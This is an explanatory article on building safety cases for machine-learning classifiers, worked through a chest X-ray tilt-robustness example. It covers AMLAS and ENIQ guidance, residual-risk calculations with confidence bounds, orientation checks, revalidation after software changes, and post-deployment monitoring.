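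*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a six-stage method for writing a safety case. The developer defines the component's role, turns the whole system's safety requirements into requirements for the model, and then gathers evidence about the data, training, verification and deployment. *Ergo, SMIRK is safe* applies AMLAS to a system that brakes for pedestrians and reports that the full process produces 34 items of evidence. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* applies AMLAS to a system for sepsis treatment.

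*A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) is a published example from medical imaging. The software already had regulatory approval, but new hazards can arise from the way a hospital uses it, so the team mapped the clinical workflow, identified hazards, and estimated the probability and severity of each before writing the safety case. Mapping a radiology workflow could show, for example, that technicians rotate some X-rays on a workstation before the classifier receives them.

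### Laying out the case

Suppose a hospital claims that tilt changes the alert decision for at most 1% of its frontal chest X-rays. The argument for this claim might have four parts.

| Part of the claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 97% of scans tilt by at most 5° | Tilts measured in 2,000 archived scans | Staff will position future patients in the same way |
| Within ±5°, tilt rarely changes the decision | Proofs for some scans, grid tests for the rest | Digital rotation reproduces a real tilt |
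| An orientation check stops most other scans | Test on the 60 archived scans beyond ±5° | A person reads the stopped scans correctly |
| The hospital runs the tested software | Matching versions, and matching outputs on stored scans | Nobody changes an earlier processing step |

In industry, the nearest equivalent is qualification. ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021) comes from a European network for inspection in nuclear power plants, but its principles also apply to manufacturing. It calls for a technical justification, which collects the reasoning and experiments, followed by a blind trial on unseen data. The trial may include flaws smaller than those the system must find, to show how far its performance exceeds the requirement. A rotation trial could likewise include angles slightly beyond the permitted range.

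### Matching the evidence to the claim

Developers often cite a proof on resized images to support a full-resolution product. If the product classifies radiographs 1,024 pixels wide, a proof for a smaller network that reads 64-pixel copies covers a different classifier. If the product shrinks each radiograph before classifying it, a proof that starts after the shrinking covers rotation of the small image, when the rotation actually happens before shrinking. The developer can fix the second mismatch by including the shrinking step in the proof.

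Hawkins and colleagues require evidence that the model in a proof behaves like the trained one, and that the test computer represents the one in use. They also warn that users can learn little about a network's performance in rain from a proof that covers one image and pixel changes of less than 0.06. A rotation certificate is easier to interpret because its range is in degrees, but it still covers only one image.

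Evidence about an orientation check can also fail to match the claim it is used to support. The check by Mitsuyama and colleagues sorts images into four orientations a quarter turn apart, so its high accuracy is evidence that it will catch images stored sideways, but not that it will stop a scan tilted by 8°.

Developers sometimes rely on the radiologist to catch the classifier's errors. ENIQ concludes that software needs qualification even when it only provides a second opinion after a person has analysed the data, because its results can influence that person. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* notes that assurance cases focused on the AI do not fully address how clinicians use it. A claim that radiologists will catch rotation errors therefore needs to be tested with radiologists.

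### Adding up the remaining risk

In the hospital's file, 3% of scans lie outside ±5°, and the orientation check catches 95% of those. The verifier certifies 80% of the scans within the range, and at most 2% of the uncertified scans in that range change label. The table applies these rates to 2,000 scans.

| Group | Scans | Label changes |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond ±5°, stopped by the check | 57 | 0 |
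| Beyond ±5°, missed by the check | 3 | 3 |
| Within ±5°, certified | 1,552 | 0 |
| Within ±5°, not certified | 388 | 7.8 |
| Total | 2,000 | 10.8 |

If $q$ is the share outside the range, $d$ the share of those that the check catches, $k$ the certified share of in-range scans and $u$ the label change rate among the rest, the total is

$$q(1-d) + (1-q)(1-k)u = 0.0015 + 0.0039 \approx 0.54\%,$$

or about 11 in 2,000 scans. If the check catches only 70%, it misses 18 out-of-range scans instead of 3. The total rises to about 1.29%, or 26 in 2,000, and the product no longer meets its 1% limit.

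The calculation overestimates errors from missed scans, because a scan tilted by 5.5° will often keep its label. It leaves out mistakes by the person who reads the stopped scans, as well as classifier errors that tilt doesn't cause.

Each rate in the formula has to come from the group of scans it applies to. The label change rate across all in-range scans is 0.4%, because the labels of certified scans never change. A developer who used 0.4% instead of the 2% rate for uncertified scans would count the benefit of the certificates twice and calculate an in-range risk of 0.08% instead of 0.39%.

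Missed disease needs its own calculation, using scans of diseased patients, because all 11 changes could be among them.

### Allowing for small samples

The 3%, 95% and 80% are estimates from samples. The 2% may already be an upper limit, since finding no label changes in 149 uncertified scans gives an upper limit of 2% at 95% confidence. The 95% catch rate is particularly uncertain because it comes from only 60 scans, and catching 57 of them is compatible with a true rate as low as 86%.

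Multiplying several upper limits makes the total hard to interpret, so counting failures directly is simpler. Suppose the 2,000 archived scans are a random sample with one scan per patient, and the check missed 3 out-of-range scans. The developer also randomly selected 745 of the in-range scans. The verifier certified 596 of these, and none of the other 149 changed label at any tested angle.

The upper limits, each at 97.5% confidence, are 0.44% for missed out-of-range scans and 0.49% for in-range label changes. Both hold together with at least 95% confidence, so the total is at most 0.93%, or about 19 in 2,000, which narrowly meets the 1% requirement. If the check had missed 18 of the 60, the upper limit would be 1.9%, or 38 in 2,000. For the uncertified scans, these limits cover only the tested angles.

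Even a perfect test result leaves some uncertainty. In *High-Throughput Classification of Radiographs Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), Rajkomar, Lingam and colleagues sorted 1,377 chest X-rays into frontal and side views without an error. The 95% confidence interval for their accuracy extended down to 99.73%, which would allow about 5 errors in 2,000 scans.

### Why an orientation check might catch only 70%

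The catch rate depends largely on which scans lie outside the range. Images stored sideways are easy to recognise. Rajkomar and colleagues mention a neural network that handled rotated and flipped chest X-rays when hospitals were first converting film to digital images. A scan tilted by 6° is harder to catch, because the check has to measure its angle accurately.

If tilts are normally distributed and 3% of scans are tilted more than 5° in either direction, the standard deviation is 2.3°. A check whose measurement error has a standard deviation of 1.5° would then catch only about 68% of those scans, since most of them lie just past 5°. Lowering the cut-off from 5° to 3° would raise the catch rate to about 96%, but would also flag more than a quarter of all scans instead of 7%.

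Another solution is to certify a wider range than the check permits. If the cut-off stays at 5° but the certificates cover ±8°, only about 0.05% of scans tilt beyond the certified range. However, the verifier will probably certify fewer scans over the wider range.

Patients with marked scoliosis may need a separate test. Mitsuyama and colleagues found that their network sometimes misclassified these patients' frontal X-rays as side views, and suggested that it may rely heavily on the spine. A tilt check that uses the spine could fail for the same patients.

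The check shouldn't rely on the labels stored with an image either. Radiologists in the same study corrected the body-part label on 3.9% of X-rays at one hospital and 12.8% at another.

### When the model misses the requirement

Narrowing the permitted range usually lets the verifier certify more scans, but it also leaves more scans outside the range. With the tilts above, 19% of scans lie beyond ±3°. A check that catches 95% of them would miss about 19 in every 2,000 scans, compared with 3 for a range of ±5°. Many of the 19 would keep their label, but the file would no longer contain evidence that they do. In a factory, a tighter fixture avoids this problem by reducing the actual angles, although parts may then jam or wear the fixture down.

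Automatic straightening can turn a correctly oriented image the wrong way. At the error rate of Jakubicek and colleagues' CT tool, software that straightened every chest X-ray would turn about 9 in 2,000 the wrong way, almost as many as the 11 label changes in the whole file. Software can also make a small tilt worse by getting its direction wrong. If it turns a scan tilted by +4° another 4° the same way, the tilt becomes 8°, which is outside the certified range.

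Software that corrects only quarter turns avoids interpolation and leaves slightly tilted scans unchanged. If the software makes smaller corrections, the developer has to include the straightening step in the tests and proofs, because rotating a scan back adds blur and padding. The software can also remeasure the angle after each correction and send the scan to a person if the tilt has not shrunk.

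A hospital can instead correct the equipment's position before the exposure. *A deep learning AI model for determining the relationship between X-Ray detectors* describes a network that determines how the patient and detector are aligned so that motors can adjust the equipment. Its accuracy was 97.84%, or about one error in 46 images. Correcting the position first avoids the blur from rotating the image digitally, but a wrong adjustment could leave part of a lung out of the image and make a second exposure necessary.

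Retraining may fix the cause, but the new version can fail on scans the old one classified correctly. The developer should therefore compare the two versions scan by scan. ENIQ describes an arrangement in which the qualified version stays in use while a second version learns from new inspections. Inspectors can't use the second version's results until that version has passed its own qualification.

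Referring uncertain images to a person can remove most of the benefit of automation. In *RobustDefect-LLM*, Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya (2026) tested a network that recognises six kinds of defect in images of steel surfaces. Their rule referred an image if the network's confidence was below 0.90 or its lead over the second choice was below 0.10. The network made two errors on the test images, and the rule referred both. But it left only 33 of the test images (12.22%) for automatic decisions. The network classified all 33 correctly, which is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 89.43%.

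Referring all 388 uncertified scans in the hospital's file would prevent about 8 label changes, or one for roughly every 50 extra readings. The hospital would also have to run the verifier on every new scan, which could take hours at full resolution. Referral by confidence is much faster, but it misses scans that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence. With either method, a rushed reader may accept the classifier's answer.

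### Changes that void the evidence

ENIQ requires developers to freeze the software before qualification, so it stops learning. ASTM's guide on assisted defect recognition (2021) likewise covers only systems whose code and parameters stay fixed after qualification. Developers should also treat every processing step between the detector and the network as part of the product.

| Change | What no longer applies | What to rerun |
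|---|---|---|
| New weights | All tests, proofs and feature measurements of the classifier | All of them; the tilt survey remains valid |
| Different resizing library | Proofs and rotation tests, if the network's input changes | Comparison of inputs, then proofs and tests if they differ |
| Another detector | Accuracy, certified fraction and physical rotation tests | Tests and proofs on scans from the new detector, and the tilt survey if positioning changes |
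| Changed cropping | Proofs and rotation tests | Both, plus a check that side markers and the lower lungs stay in the frame |
| Different numerical precision | Proofs whose margins may be smaller than the new rounding error | Rounding analysis and rotation tests |

Two libraries that both offer "bilinear" resizing can produce different images. Suppose software shrinks a radiograph from 1,024 to 256 pixels wide, so that each new pixel replaces a block of 16 old ones. A library that averages all 16 keeps a quarter of the contrast of a vertical crack one pixel wide. A library that interpolates between only the four pixels nearest the block's centre keeps half the contrast if the crack runs through one of the block's two middle columns, and loses the crack if it runs through an outer one.

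Lower precision can erase a small certified margin. In the common 16-bit format, neighbouring values between 2 and 4 are about 0.002 apart. Two scores in that range that differ by 0.001 may therefore round to the same value, even before errors from earlier layers add up.

The developer can detect many of these changes by storing a few hundred reference scans along with the exact pixel values that reach the network and the resulting scores. After an update, software processes the scans again and compares the results. If the pixel values differ, the developer has to rerun the proofs and tests. Matching results on the reference scans do not rule out differences on other scans, so the developer also needs to know what the update changed.

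Hawkins and colleagues require the developer to repeat the deployment stage for every update of the component. They also suggest running a new system in the real setting while a stable one remains in use. ENIQ sometimes allows developers to reuse earlier evidence, for instance if they can show that the data the system receives has not changed.

### Monitoring after release

The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) recommends that hospitals track how often the software and radiologists disagree, compare results across scanners, and watch for changes in the patient population. It also advises extra vigilance after any change to the model, scanner or image-processing software. UK rules require an inventory that includes each product's current version and installation year. Those entries wouldn't show a new detector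 or resizing library, so the hospital needs to record these separately.

The hospital should also monitor the distribution of scan tilts. If a new portable X-ray unit doubled the share of scans beyond ±5° from 3% to 6%, the total risk would rise from 0.54% to about 0.68%, even though the classifier had not changed. Grouping the classifier's disagreements with radiologists by tilt would show whether they become more common at larger angles.

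To estimate how many out-of-range scans the orientation check misses, the hospital has to measure the tilt in a random sample of the scans that passed, because the number of flagged scans doesn't show this. If the hospital measures 200 a month, it should find about one missed scan in three months when the check catches 95% of out-of-range scans, and five or six when it catches 70%. With a smaller sample, the hospital would need longer to tell these two rates apart.

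ENIQ points out that inspections offer far more opportunities for false alarms than for misses, so if performance deteriorates in a factory, false alarms will probably rise first. However, a tilted crack that loses contrast may be missed without causing any false alarms. The factory should therefore also rescan test parts with known cracks at the limits of the permitted rotation range.

Hawkins and colleagues require a way to reduce the risk when monitoring shows that an assumption no longer holds. The hospital might stop using the classifier's alerts for scans from the affected X-ray unit and have radiologists read those scans in the usual order until the developer has repeated the tests.
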